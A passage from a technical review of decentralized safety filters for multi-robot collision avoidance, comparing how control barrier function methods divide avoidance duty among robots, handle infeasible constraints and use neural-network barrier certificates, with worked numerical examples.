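Nearly all the improvement came from the robots that can only drive forward and, to a lesser degree, the car-like ones. The rule made little difference for robots that can move freely or turn on the spot. The comparison counts unsolvable QPs, so it doesn't show how many violations the better shares prevented. The final check covers only one pair at a time, so the constraints from several neighbors can still together require more than a robot can do.

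### Giving one robot the whole duty

*Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (Autenrieb and Spiller, 2025) uses an auction to decide which robot in a pair must avoid the other. When a pair is in danger, each robot calculates how much it would have to change its nominal command to enforce the collision-avoidance constraint alone. Its bid is the square of this change, or infinity if the necessary command exceeds its limits. Neighbors exchange bids, and the lower bidder takes on the constraint unless it already has its maximum number of duties. If neither robot can enforce the constraint alone, both enforce it until one can. Robots that are dangerously close always keep their constraints, whatever the result of the auction.

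The auction differs from a split of 100% and 0%, under which the robot with a share of zero still may not accelerate toward the other. The auction removes the loser's constraint altogether, so the winner has to assume something about what the loser will do. In Autenrieb and Spiller's method, the winner assumes without communication that the loser keeps its velocity, and with communication that the loser accelerates away as hard as the winner does. The second assumption fits badly with an auction that frees the loser from any duty to avoid. If the loser keeps its velocity, the winner supplies only half of the acceleration needed.

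The robots must also agree on who won. If both believe they won, they overreact, which is safe. If lost or outdated messages lead each to believe the other won, neither reacts until they come close enough to trigger the forced constraints. Autenrieb and Spiller simulated 3, 8 and 20 robots in a 6 m by 6 m area and report safe motion in all three cases, but give no comparison with divided shares.

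A later version, *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026), replaces the auction with an integer program, an optimization over yes-or-no decisions. A coordination layer with information about all the interactions assigns each constraint to at least one robot, minimizing the total objective, and broadcasts the result. All the robots then use the same assignment, but they again depend on a global computation and the links that carry its result.

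To make the program fast enough, Autenrieb and colleagues assume that the cost of a duty doesn't depend on a robot's other duties. They also drop the auction's limit on the number of duties per robot. The pairs are then independent, so the best assignment gives each constraint to whichever robot of the pair has the lower cost. Two neighbors could work that out by comparing two numbers. The assumption about costs also fails for a robot caught between neighbors. If it must accelerate at 1 m/s² in each of two directions 120° apart, the squared change is 4, while the separate costs add up to 2.

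In a simulation of 100 robots, the assignment cut the time until all had reached their goals from 22.60 to 7.50 seconds. In the comparison run, both robots in every pair enforced the constraint, and their paths visibly oscillated. The result shows that robots take longer when both react to the same danger, but it doesn't show how the assignment would compare with well-chosen shares. The simulation also had no limits on acceleration, so a robot with many duties could always carry them out. The safety proof assumes that every robot's QP has a solution under any assignment, and that no released robot accelerates toward its neighbor harder than the neighbor assumed.

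### Shares from social preference

Psychologists use the term "social value orientation" for how a person weighs their own reward against other people's. Lyu, Luo and Dolan (2022), in *Responsibility-associated Multi-agent Collision Avoidance with Social Preferences*, turn this into a rule for velocity-controlled robots. Each robot has a score θ, which is low for an egoistic robot and high for an altruistic one. For a pair, they compute the angle

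φi = θi/(θi + θj) · 90°

and give robot i the fraction cos²φi of the allowance. The two angles add up to 90°, so the two fractions add up to one.

With scores of 1 and 3, the angles are 22.5° and 67.5°, and the fractions are 85% and 15%. If the pair may close at 0.375 m/s, the more egoistic robot may approach at 0.32 m/s and the other at 0.055 m/s. Only the ratio of the scores matters, so two robots with equal scores get half each, even if both are very altruistic.

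The robots have to share their scores, and the method accepts them as reported. A robot that reported a falsely low score would get a larger share of the allowance. If both robots in a pair acted on a score of zero for themselves and a positive score for the other, each would take the whole allowance. They would approach each other twice as fast as intended but would still keep the minimum distance, because both are velocity-controlled.

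### Responsibility fitted to human driving

Human drivers don't announce their shares, so researchers try to infer them from how people drive. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, start from drivers' duty to take reasonable care, which lets people avoid collisions without explicit coordination. They learn from real driving data how the allocation depends on the situation. An autonomous car can then count on some help from other drivers instead of preparing for the worst from all of them. Cosner and colleagues also use the method for forensic analysis of unsafe driving.

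In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) define responsibility as a driver's willingness to depart from what they want to do. They imagine a filter that controls all the cars at once and minimizes a weighted sum of their squared departures from their desired commands, with one weight per car. A car with a higher weight departs less, so it has less responsibility. In the earlier head-on example, two robots exceeded their allowed closing speed by 0.225 m/s. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first would slow down by 0.045 m/s and the second by 0.18 m/s.

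Nobody can observe these weights directly, so the method assumes a desired command for each driver, runs the filter with trial weights, and compares the result with the driver's actual acceleration. Training adjusts a neural network to produce weights that make the two match as closely as possible. An earlier version gave one set of weights for each scene, but the new one gives a probability distribution because the same scene can end with either driver yielding. In a test on artificial data, where a coin toss decided which of two vehicles had most of the responsibility, the network recovered both possibilities.

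The real data were five minutes of drone recordings of one intersection, with about 30,000 data points. In one episode, a blue car was crossing, a red car was waiting for it, and a green car was arriving. At first the distribution for the green car had two peaks, one for speeding up and one for slowing down. As the green car came closer, more of the responsibility shifted to it, which fits the custom that the later arrival waits. The blue car, which had arrived first, had low responsibility throughout.

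Remy and colleagues checked the weights indirectly by using them to predict each car's path over the next second. The average error was 0.18 to 0.22 m, depending on the variant, compared with 0.41 m if every car followed its assumed desired command. A similar network that predicted accelerations directly, without responsibility weights, had an error of 0.14 m. Most cars in the data were moving at constant speed, and two of the five variants learned to give every car the same weight in every scene. The other three allowed negative weights, which reward a driver for departing from the desired command and are hard to interpret as shares of responsibility.

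The result also depends on Remy and colleagues' assumption that every driver wants to go 10 m/s, the highest speed in the scene. Their model contains no road signs. If a driver slows down for a stop line or prefers to go 6 m/s, the model can only treat the lower speed as making way for others.

Even a perfect fit would describe how people drive, not how they should. If drivers of large vehicles habitually force cyclists aside, the fitted shares will assign most of the duty to the cyclists and will predict the next encounter well. A forensic analysis can use such shares to show that a driver did less to avoid a collision than others usually do in the same situation, but judging whether the usual conduct was careful enough requires a standard from outside the data. Fitted shares also don't bind anyone, so a car that relies on them is at risk from any driver who ignores them.

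### A nimble robot and an urgent load

The rules differ most when one robot is better at avoiding and the other has more reason to keep going. Suppose a nimble robot with an acceleration limit of 1.2 m/s² meets a cumbersome one head-on, and the cumbersome one has a limit of 0.6 m/s² and is carrying an urgent load. They have 0.4 m to spare, so the highest safe closing speed is 1.2 m/s. With γ = 1, the barrier condition requires 1.14 m/s² of total braking at a closing speed of 0.8 m/s, and 1.49 m/s² at 1.0 m/s. The table applies each rule to both cases. For the last row, both nominal accelerations are zero, and a robot with the whole duty assumes that the other keeps its velocity.

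| Rule | Braking at 0.8 m/s, nimble / cumbersome (m/s²) | Braking at 1.0 m/s, nimble / cumbersome (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 0.57 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.75 (too much for the cumbersome robot) |
| By acceleration limit | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.99 / 0.50 |
| By directional capability, both equally far below their nominal speeds | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.99 / 0.50 |
| By directional capability, cumbersome robot four times as far below | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.60 |
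| Whole duty to the lower bidder | 1.14 / 0 | neither can do it alone |

At 1.0 m/s, the two robots can together brake at 1.8 m/s², which is more than enough to avoid a collision. Dividing the required braking equally still fails, as does assigning all of it to one robot.

Only some of the rules respond to urgency, and one responds in the wrong direction. The capability rule multiplies a robot's ability to recover its progress by how far it is from its nominal velocity, so an urgent robot slowed by traffic gets more of the duty until it reaches its braking limit. In the auction, by contrast, a robot whose nominal command is to accelerate hard would have to change that command more, so it bids higher and is more likely to escape the duty. This helps the robot with the urgent load, but it also helps any robot with an aggressive controller, whether or not its task is urgent.

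A designer can include urgency in the acceleration-limit rule by giving the cumbersome robot a larger γ. Raising γ from 1 to 4 lowers that robot's required braking at 0.8 m/s from 0.38 to 0.31 m/s². The reduction comes from the slack γh³, which falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, so the robot may brake later but must eventually brake just as hard.

Social preference scores could express the urgency directly, but the rule of Lyu and colleagues would need changes for robots commanded by acceleration. A score of 1 for the urgent robot and 3 for the nimble one gives the urgent robot 85% of b. A larger share gives a robot more freedom when b is the acceleration allowed, but here b is the braking required. The urgent robot would have to brake at 0.97 m/s², but its limit is 0.6 m/s².

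## When no safe command exists

A robot with several neighbors may have no command that meets all its constraints, even when it could easily meet each one on its own. Each constraint rules out the commands on one side of a line, and the QP must find a command that is on the permitted side of every line and within the actuator limits. Two constraints that push the robot in opposite directions may have no permitted command in common.

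Velocity-controlled robots in a safe state can always stop by commanding zero velocity. Robots with inertia have no such command, because zero acceleration only keeps them moving at their current velocity.

### Three robots in a row

Suppose three robots move along a line, and each can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in either direction. Accelerations to the right count as positive. At the robots' current positions and speeds, the barrier conditions require the left pair to accelerate apart at 0.8 m/s² or more and the right pair at 0.7 m/s² or more:

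aM − aL ≥ 0.8

aR − aM ≥ 0.7

If each pair of neighbors splits its constraint equally, the left robot needs aL ≤ −0.4 and the right robot needs aR ≥ 0.35, and both can comply. The middle robot needs aM ≥ 0.4 for one neighbor and aM ≤ −0.35 for the other. No acceleration satisfies both, although either one alone would take less than half of the robot's maximum acceleration. Splitting the constraints in proportion to the robots' acceleration limits fails too, because the limits are equal and so give the same split.

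If the outer robots take full responsibility for avoiding collisions, they accelerate at −0.8 and 0.7 m/s² while the middle robot keeps its velocity. Both pairs then meet their safety conditions, and no robot exceeds its acceleration limit.

Other conflicts remain no matter how the robots divide the duty. Suppose the left pair needs a relative acceleration of at least 1.2 m/s² and the right pair at least 1.1 m/s². Either pair alone could meet its requirement, since each can reach 2 m/s². But adding the two conditions gives aR − aL ≥ 2.3 m/s², and the outer robots can reach only 2 m/s². The middle robot can't make up the difference, because any acceleration that helps one pair hurts the other by the same amount.

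A standard solver reports only that the QP has no solution, so the robot needs another way to choose a command. In *Density-Driven Area Coverage for Nonholonomic Multi-Robot Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2026), the robot stops. The paper calls this a "safe degradation mechanism" but states that it does not guarantee the barrier condition. Stopping controls only the robot's own part of the relative motion, so a neighbor can still move toward it.

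### Loosening the constraints

In their 2017 paper, Wang and colleagues offer a relaxed certificate, which multiplies the permitted rate of decrease by a factor k of at least 1:

dh/dt ≥ −k · γh³

The robot's QP chooses k for each neighbor along with the acceleration, and its objective penalizes moving k away from 1. The safety proof still holds because k multiplies a term that is zero at the edge of the safe set. In a simulation of two robots driving to their goals, the basic filter changed the nominal commands for 4.5 seconds and the relaxed one for 2.9 seconds.

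The relaxation also makes the robots approach each other more aggressively, and it has no effect at the edge. If both pairs in the three-robot example are at the edge, the required 0.8 and 0.7 m/s² contain no slack to enlarge, so no value of k resolves the conflict. Wang and colleagues therefore list the relaxed version as safe whenever its QP has a solution, but do not guarantee that it has one.

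A designer can also add a slack variable δ, which relaxes the barrier condition to dh/dt ≥ −κ(h) − δ at a penalty in the QP. If every constraint has its own unlimited slack, the QP always returns a command, though not necessarily a safe one. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance*, combine slack variables with an additional constraint that makes a drone's other constraints less likely to conflict. In their simulations of dense traffic, this greatly reduced infeasibility but did not rule it out.

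*A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* restores a guarantee by enlarging the safety margin in advance to allow for the slack. If κ(h) = γh and the slack never exceeds δm, then h can't fall below −δm/γ. To protect a margin d, the controller therefore uses a larger margin d₀, chosen so that d₀² ≥ d² + δm/γ. For example, with γ = 1.3 and slack of up to 9.1 m²/s, protecting a margin of 3 m takes a working margin of 4 m. A heavier penalty can't remove all the slack, because some of it comes from the robots' limited braking. The method uses a central controller and applies to robots that follow fixed corridors through a crossing.

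### Keeping room to stop

The stricter certificate in the 2017 paper ensures that the robots can always brake to a standstill. A robot with speed v and acceleration limit α needs a distance of v²/(2α) to stop. The new barrier function is nonnegative only if every point on one robot's stopping path is at least Ds from every point on the other's. Each robot uses its QP's solution when one exists. Otherwise it brakes as hard as it can, and then stands still until the QP has a solution again.

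The braking version requires more space between robots. If both acceleration limits are 1 m/s², the basic barrier allows a robot driving at 2 m/s toward a parked one to come within 1 m of the minimum distance, because it assumes the parked robot will back away. The braking version requires 2 m beyond the minimum distance. For two robots driving in convoy at 1 m/s, the required spare distance rises from zero to 0.5 m. In the two-robot simulation, the braking version changed the nominal commands for 5.4 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the basic one.

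Wang and colleagues state their theorem for a single robot, which always remains safe if it starts safe and uses this controller. But the proof relies on a lemma in which both robots of a pair brake, and the theorem fails for a robot whose neighbor doesn't cooperate. In the earlier example where one robot failed to brake, the pair had 1 m to spare and closed at 2 m/s. If each robot drives at 1 m/s, this state also satisfies the stricter certificate. With a minimum distance of 0.5 m between centers, however, the robot that kept its velocity would reach the center of the braking robot just as that robot came to rest.

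The proof also leaves out the case where a neighbor follows the controller but its own constraint does not require full braking. For example, with the same limits and minimum distance, two robots drive toward each other at 0.5 m/s and 1.5 m/s. When they are 1.25 m farther apart than the minimum distance, they are at the edge of the stricter safe set, and only full braking by both keeps them in it. The published equations require the slower robot to brake at 2.9 m/s² and the faster one at 0.37 m/s². The slower robot has no solution, so it brakes at its limit of 1 m/s². The faster robot has a solution and may brake at only 0.37 m/s². If it does, the pair leaves the stricter safe set even though both robots followed the controller.

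To close this gap, both robots would have to brake whenever either one has to. Their other neighbors would then have to brake too, and so on through the group, so the robots would need to communicate.

### Barriers built around actuator limits

A designer can shrink the safe set until the available actuators can always keep the robot inside it, instead of adding an emergency maneuver. Garg and colleagues describe how to do this with input-constrained control barrier functions. The designer starts with the original function h and derives a second function that is nonnegative wherever even the least helpful allowed command would satisfy h's barrier condition. The designer derives a third function from the second in the same way, and continues until some allowed command satisfies the last function's barrier condition at every state where all the functions are nonnegative. These states form an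 inner safe set that the robot never has to leave.

They return to the earlier cruise-control problem, which requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds of driving, and limit the car's braking to a quarter of gravity, about 2.45 m/s². Ignoring drag, a car at the minimum gap can preserve it only while driving at most 4.4 m/s faster than the car in front. With a standard barrier filter, the car reached the braking limit after 5.9 seconds and then left the safe set. The filter with the inner safe set started braking at 2.9 seconds and kept the car safe throughout.

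The car's choices are restricted even in some states that would have been harmless, and the designer has more work to do. Garg and colleagues chose the functions in the example arbitrarily and checked the result by numerical optimization. In 2023 they had no systematic way to choose them, and they listed handling several barriers at once under actuator limits as an open problem, which a robot among many neighbors faces. Researchers have since trained neural networks to find barriers that account for actuator limits.

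### Backup maneuvers

The backup-recoverability filter that Kim and colleagues published in October 2026 allows a robot to carry out a command only if an escape remains available afterward. Each robot has a backup maneuver that brings it to rest within its own limits. A car-like robot, for example, must brake without exceeding the steering angle it can manage at its current speed. The filter simulates the backup maneuvers of a pair of robots until both have stopped, and checks the distance between them and their closing speed along the way.

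At every step, the robot has a desired command from an ordinary barrier filter and a backup command. The recoverability filter starts with the pure desired command and mixes in more of the backup until the robot can execute the mixture and the backup maneuvers are still safe from the state it leads to. The pure backup always meets both conditions, because if a maneuver is safe to the end, the rest of it is still safe after one step. The filter therefore always has a command to use, even when the QP behind the desired command has no solution.

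The proof assumes that all the robots run the recoverability filter, and that every pair can recover at the start or when it first comes within range. In 150 simulated trials of this filter with 10, 20 or 30 robots of five kinds, no pair violated the required distance. The barrier filter alone led to violations in 86% of the trials with 30 robots. That filter brought more robots to their goals (90.2% against 85.6%), but only 79.5% arrived without a violation. In a physical test, all five wheeled robots reached their goals under the recoverability filter, while the barrier filter alone led to a collision.

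Checking the closing speed as well as the distance gives the filter time to react. Kim and colleagues tested this on recorded runs of the barrier filter alone. Checking only the distance along the backup maneuvers warned of 67% to 77% of the later violations, typically 0.10 to 0.15 seconds ahead. Also checking the closing speed warned of at least 97.8%, typically 0.85 seconds ahead.

All the robots in a connected group, meaning those linked by a chain of close pairs, use the same proportion of backup in their mixtures. Kim and colleagues also tried letting each robot choose its own proportion. In 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots, two neighbors then chose commands that each had approved separately but that failed the check together. The braking proof has the same kind of gap. The common proportion removed these failures, but it means one tight encounter can slow down every robot in the group,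 and robots near others used the pure backup in 8.6% of their steps instead of 0.7%.

The choice of maneuver also matters. When the filter assumed the same braking behavior for all five kinds of robot, violations returned in 28% of the trials with 30 robots. A state that fails the check may also be recoverable, since another maneuver might have worked.

Stopping safely can lead to deadlock. This differs from infeasibility because deadlocked robots usually have a safe command, which is to stand still. Wang and colleagues resolve many deadlocks by nudging all the robots involved to the same side, so that they circle past each other. This doesn't work if the constraints allow no other command. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* points out that the braking version can turn an infeasible QP into such a deadlock.

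### Measuring the conflict

The remedies so far avoid a conflict or respond to it without finding its cause. In *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, Sah and Keshavan (2026) define the feasibility reserve, M(x), where x is the team's state. This number can be used to determine whether safe commands exist for the whole team and, if they don't, what prevents them.

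Each constraint k has a bound b_k, which is negative when the robots must accelerate apart, as in the earlier pairwise condition. In the three-robot example, the two bounds are −0.8 and −0.7. To compute the reserve, give every constraint a weight λ_k of zero or more, with all the weights adding up to one, and combine the constraints into a single weighted sum. Let S_i(λ) be the most that robot i can contribute to this sum within its actuator limits. Then

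M(x) = min over λ of [ Σ λ_k b_k + Σ S_i(λ) ]

The first sum measures the correction that the constraints require, and it is negative when correction is needed. The second measures how much correction the actuators can provide. Safe commands exist exactly when M(x) ≥ 0.

If supply falls short of demand for some weighting, no allowed commands can satisfy the weighted sum of the constraints, so none can satisfy all the constraints in it. For the converse, the combinations of constraint values that the robots can produce form a convex set. If no combination in the set has all its values at least zero, a plane separates the set from the region where all values are at least zero, and the plane's coefficients give a weighting that makes M negative.

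In the three-robot example, let the left pair have weight λ and the right pair 1 − λ. The outer robots can contribute λ and 1 − λ, a total of 1. The middle robot can contribute |2λ − 1|, because its effects on the two pairs partly cancel. The minimum is at λ = 0.5, where the middle robot contributes nothing, so M = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Safe commands therefore exist, and the failure came from the division into halves. With requirements of 1.2 and 1.1 m/s², M = 1 − 1.15 = −0.15, so the team has no safe commands.

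Sah and Keshavan prove that, in the standard construction, gains such as γ affect only the demand. A larger γ can resolve a conflict by temporarily allowing h to fall faster, but it can't increase what the actuators supply. The relaxed certificates lower the demand in the same way. The proof has one exception, for a gain that depends on additional parts of the state. That gain's effect also vanishes at a boundary of the permitted states, so it helps more before a conflict than during one.

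Stronger motors usually increase the supply, but in some states they make no difference. If two hovercraft side by side are sliding toward each other and their thrusters push only forward and backward, no amount of thrust will separate them until they turn. Sah and Keshavan give a less obvious case, in which such vehicles stand at the corners of a regular polygon, each facing along the circle through the corners. With equal weights, the useful direction for each vehicle is straight outward, but it has no thrust in that direction. These vehicles are at rest and may need no correction, but if the weighted demand exceeded zero, extra thrust would not help. Sah and Keshavan leave open whether moving teams get into such states, though robots that can accelerate in every direction never do.

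The weights at the minimum also help locate the conflict. In simulations with 6 to 16 vehicles, Sah and Keshavan collected 52 conflicts, each with between 8 and 78 active constraints. Dropping the constraint of the pair identified by the weights restored feasibility in 94% of cases. Dropping the constraint of the closest pair, or of the pair with the lowest barrier value, restored it in only 4% to 6%. A designer can use the weights to find which encounter the team couldn't handle, but dropping the constraint doesn't make that pair safe.

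### Choosing the shares by linear program

The same analysis leads to a method for dividing the duty. For any set of shares, each robot has a local margin, the amount by which it can satisfy its tightest constraint. If the margin is negative, the robot's QP has no solution. Sah and Keshavan choose the shares that make the smallest margin in the team as large as possible.

When the actuator limits are flat-sided, such as a separate bound on each command, this is a linear program, an optimization with a linear objective and linear constraints. Its unknowns are the shares, a trial command for each robot and a number t. It maximizes t under three conditions:

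- Every robot satisfies its share of every constraint by at least t.
- The shares of each constraint are nonnegative and add up to one.
- Every trial command is within the robot's actuator limits.

If the best value, t*, is zero or more, each robot solves its own QP using its assigned shares. The robots don't use the trial commands in this case, because those commands ignore their tasks. If t* is negative, no division of the shares makes every robot's QP feasible, so the robots carry out the trial commands, which minimize the worst shortfall. The program may change the shares at every step because any valid shares preserve the joint constraint.

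In the original three-robot example, the program finds the division that gives the outer robots the whole duty. The table compares it with two harder cases:

| Required separation, left / right (m/s²) | Reserve M | Best margin t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | The outer robots take the whole duty |
| 1.05 / 0.7 | 0.125 | −0.017 | Safe commands exist, but no division works |
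| 1.2 / 1.1 | −0.15 | −0.075 | No safe commands exist |

In the second case, the accelerations −1, 0.05 and 0.75 m/s² satisfy the constraints for both pairs. The left robot can accelerate away at only 1 m/s², so the middle robot has to accelerate slightly toward the right one, which compensates by accelerating away. Shares between zero and one never allow this, because when two robots must separate, such shares forbid either one to accelerate toward the other. A positive M with a negative t* therefore results from giving each robot its own constraints.

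Sah and Keshavan tested the method on 320 simulated tasks, half with identical vehicles and half with vehicles whose acceleration limits varied up to fourfold. Teams of 6 to 12 crossed a square 5.2 m wide, and each vehicle could accelerate only along its heading. Every rule faced the same tasks. For the mixed teams, QPs had no solution in these percentages of control steps:

| Rule | 6 robots | 8 robots | 10 robots | 12 robots | All teams |
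|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 28.9% | 46.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 51.0% |
| Capability-based shares | 23.9% | 43.9% | 61.2% | 68.0% | 49.2% |
| Linear program | 6.3% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| Centralized filter | 5.7% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |

For identical vehicles, the overall figure fell from 50.4% with equal halves to 6.0% with the linear program, compared with 6.8% for the centralized filter. A centralized filter has a solution at any state where some division has one, so the linear program's figure must be lower because the runs passed through different states.

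The linear program improved safety as well. In the mixed teams, vehicles violated the minimum distance in 118 of 160 runs with equal halves, 121 with capability-based shares and 24 with the linear program. Capability-based shares had helped in the earlier simulations of 30 robots, but those robots had more room, and most could maneuver more freely. The linear program considers all of a robot's neighbors at once.

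Even when no division worked, the coordinated trial commands reduced the number of infeasible steps. In a separate test, this happened in 24 runs, where 10.7% of steps were infeasible, compared with 17.3% when each robot loosened its constraints independently.

The 24 runs with violations show the method's main limit. A reserve of zero or more certifies that safe commands exist now, but the team may be heading for a state where none do. Unlike the reserve, the backup maneuvers account for the robots' motion until they stop. The linear program also needs every robot's state in one place, so only the final QPs are decentralized. Sah and Keshavan have not yet tested the method on physical robots.

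## Barrier certificates learned by neural networks

All the methods so far start from a barrier function written by hand. For robots that can accelerate equally well in every direction, the formula comes from the braking distance. A formula for a quadrotor is harder to write because twelve numbers describe its position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and its four motors have limited thrust. It must also tilt before it can brake, so its stopping distance depends on how it is tilted and turning. The quadrotor certificates described earlier avoided the problem by assuming unlimited commands and then slowing the planned path.

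Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) note in *GCBF+* that there is no systematic way to write a barrier by hand for many robots with actuator limits. The search for polynomial barriers mentioned earlier takes exponentially more computation as the degree of the polynomials grows. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to serve as barriers. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce a "loss", which measures how badly the network violates the desired conditions at sample states.

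### Networks that accept any number of neighbors

An ordinary network takes a list of fixed length, but the number of neighbors around a robot changes. In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) run the same small network on each neighbor separately and then take the maximum of the results. For example, if the small network turns one neighbor's position and velocity into (0.2, 0.9, 0) and another's into (0.7, 0.1, 0.4), taking the larger number in each place gives (0.7, 0.9, 0.4). A third neighbor may raise some of these numbers, but the list will still have three, and the order of the neighbors doesn't matter. A second network computes the barrier value from this list and the robot's own state.

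GCBF+ uses a graph neural network, which works in a similar way. (GCBF stands for graph control barrier function.) A graph consists of nodes and of edges that connect them. Here the nodes are the robots, their goals, and the points where a robot's laser range finder detects an obstacle. An edge connects a robot to its goal and to everything else within its sensing radius. The barrier value takes four steps to compute:

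- One network turns each edge into a list of numbers, using the types of the two nodes and their relative position and velocity.
- A second network gives each edge a weight, and the weights add up to one.
- A third network processes each edge's list again, and the robot takes the weighted average of the results.
- A fourth network turns this average into the barrier value h.

With these weights, a neighbor can enter the sensing radius without making h jump. In simulations, a neighbor's weight approached zero as its distance approached the radius, although the loss didn't explicitly require this. The weighting formula can't produce an exact zero, however, so a trained network meets this condition only approximately.

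### Training a barrier and a policy together

Qin and colleagues train two networks at once. One is the barrier, and the other is a policy, which computes a robot's command from its own state and the states of its neighbors. The loss has four terms, where m is a margin of 0.01:

- At starting states, max(0, m − h) penalizes a barrier value that is too low.
- At dangerous states, where a robot is closer than the safe distance to something, max(0, m + h) penalizes a value that is not clearly negative.
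- At states where h ≥ 0, max(0, m − dh/dt − κ(h)) penalizes a violation of the barrier condition.
- At all sampled states, the distance between the policy's command and the nominal command, multiplied by 0.1, keeps the robots heading for their goals.

The third term trains the policy as well as the barrier. A simulator moves the robots forward by one short time step, and the change in h divided by the step length gives dh/dt. This change depends on the commands of the robot and its neighbors, so the training procedure can calculate how each command affected h and adjust the policy accordingly. Training alternates between running the current policy to collect new states and updating both networks, because changing the policy leads the robots into different states.

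The learned barrier can also correct commands during operation. If a command violates the barrier condition, the robot changes it in small steps until the condition holds or the robot reaches a step limit.

Qin and colleagues trained the networks with 8 simulated drones and tested them with up to 1,024. In a maze with 1,024 drones, the safety rate was 97.4% without corrections and 99.6% with them, and corrections were made in 17% of the steps. The rate is averaged over both drones and time, so at 99.6%, four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to something at a typical moment. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee safety, because the barrier conditions may fail at states that did not occur in training.

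### Labels from looking ahead

The first graph version, GCBF (2023), switched between the nominal controller and a learned one. This switching could cause deadlocks, and the method did not account for actuator limits. GCBF+ changed both which states count as safe in training and which commands the policy is trained to imitate.

A collision-free state can still be unsafe. In the earlier braking example, two robots closing at 2.5 m/s with 1 m to spare could not stop in time. A barrier that is positive at such a state can't satisfy the barrier condition afterward. Zhang and colleagues therefore simulate the current policy for T steps from each sampled state. They label the state safe if no collision occurs and unsafe if the robot is already in a collision. They leave all other states unlabeled, since a better policy might still avoid the collision.

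For most robot models, T is 32 steps of 0.03 seconds, or just under a second. In the braking example, the robots reach the minimum distance after half a second even if both brake fully, so the state does not receive a safe label. With T = 4, the simulation would stop after 0.12 seconds and the state would wrongly count as safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the safety rate dropped at T = 4. Even 32 steps can be too few. If the same robots are 4 m beyond the minimum distance and closing at 4.1 m/s, they can't stop in time either, but they take 1.6 seconds to reach the minimum distance, and the simulation ends before then.

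The GCBF+ loss for one robot adds up the following terms over the sampled states, where [x]₊ means max(0, x):

0.2 · [0.02 − dh/dt − h]₊ + [0.02 − h]₊ (safe states only) + [0.02 + h]₊ (unsafe states only) + η · ‖u − u_QP‖

For example, if h is 0.1 at a safe state and falling at 0.15 per second, the first term is 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014 and the second is zero. An unsafe state with h = 0.05 adds 0.07 through the third term.

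In the last term, u is the policy's command, η is a small weight, and u_QP is the command from a centralized safety filter that uses the latest version of the learned barrier. Earlier methods compared the policy's command with the nominal command instead. If the nominal command leads into an obstacle, no policy can both imitate it and satisfy the barrier condition, so the result depends on how the designer weights the two goals. The filtered command satisfies the condition, so both parts of the loss can reach zero together.

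The centralized filter is needed only in training. Afterward, each robot runs its own copy of the 1.5-megabyte policy network, and no QP checks the commands. The robots have no explicit responsibility shares and rely on their neighbors to follow the same policy as in training.

### One barrier for a team of any size

Qin and colleagues proved that a team is safe if every robot satisfies its own decentralized barrier condition. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a single function h that all the robots share, whatever their number. They call h a graph control barrier function if some policy exists for which h has these properties:

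- When all the robots use the policy, the barrier condition holds for every robot at every state of the team.
- The value of h for a robot does not change when a neighbor at the edge of its sensing radius is dropped.
- The slope of h with respect to that neighbor's state is zero at the edge.

The theorem also requires that no robot is in a collision whenever h ≥ 0 for every robot. Under these conditions, no collision ever occurs if the team starts with h ≥ 0 for every robot and the commands always satisfy every robot's barrier condition and are locally Lipschitz in the state (a stronger form of continuity).

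The proof divides time into intervals in which no robot gains or loses a neighbor. Within an interval, the barrier condition keeps every h from becoming negative, as usual. When a neighbor enters or leaves, h and its rate of change don't jump, so the same argument applies in the next interval.

Zhang and colleagues assume that all the robots have the same dynamics. They suggest extending the method to mixed teams by adding each robot's type to the node labels, but leave this to future work. They also assume that the sensing radius is large enough for a safe command to exist when an obstacle first comes into view.

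The theorem applies only if the barrier condition holds in teams of every size, so it doesn't show that training with 8 robots is enough for a team of 1,000. A robot's dh/dt depends on its neighbors' commands, and those depend on the neighbors' own neighbors, so a large crowd can produce situations that a small team never encounters. The three-dimensional simulations used a sensing radius of 0.5. Ignoring the effect of the walls, a drone had about half a neighbor in range on average during training, when 8 drones were placed at random in a cube with sides of 2 units, and about eight when 1,024 drones were in a cube with sides of 4 units.

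### A valid barrier and a trained network

The safety proof shows that a valid barrier keeps the robots safe, but not that any particular trained network is a valid barrier. A training loss of zero shows only that the barrier conditions hold at the sampled states. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) therefore guarantees safety only if the barrier is valid for the policy in use.

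Qin and colleagues derive a statistical bound on how often the conditions fail along new trajectories. The bound tightens with more training data, but it applies only if the new trajectories come from the same distribution as the training data. It is also weaker than a guarantee that the conditions hold in every state, because it allows a small probability of failure.

A test with few or no collisions doesn't establish that the barrier is valid, because the robots may never reach the states where the barrier fails. If a collision occurs, at least one of the theorem's premises was false, since the theorem rules out collisions when its premises hold. The robots may have started outside the safe set, the network may have violated the barrier condition, or the time steps may have been too long.

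Failure to train a valid barrier doesn't show that the robots are unsafe. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gives a theorem that a system is safe exactly when a barrier certificate for it exists, for a family of certificates that includes the classical kind. A certificate may exist but be too complicated for the chosen network, or training may have missed it.

### Tests with up to 1,024 robots

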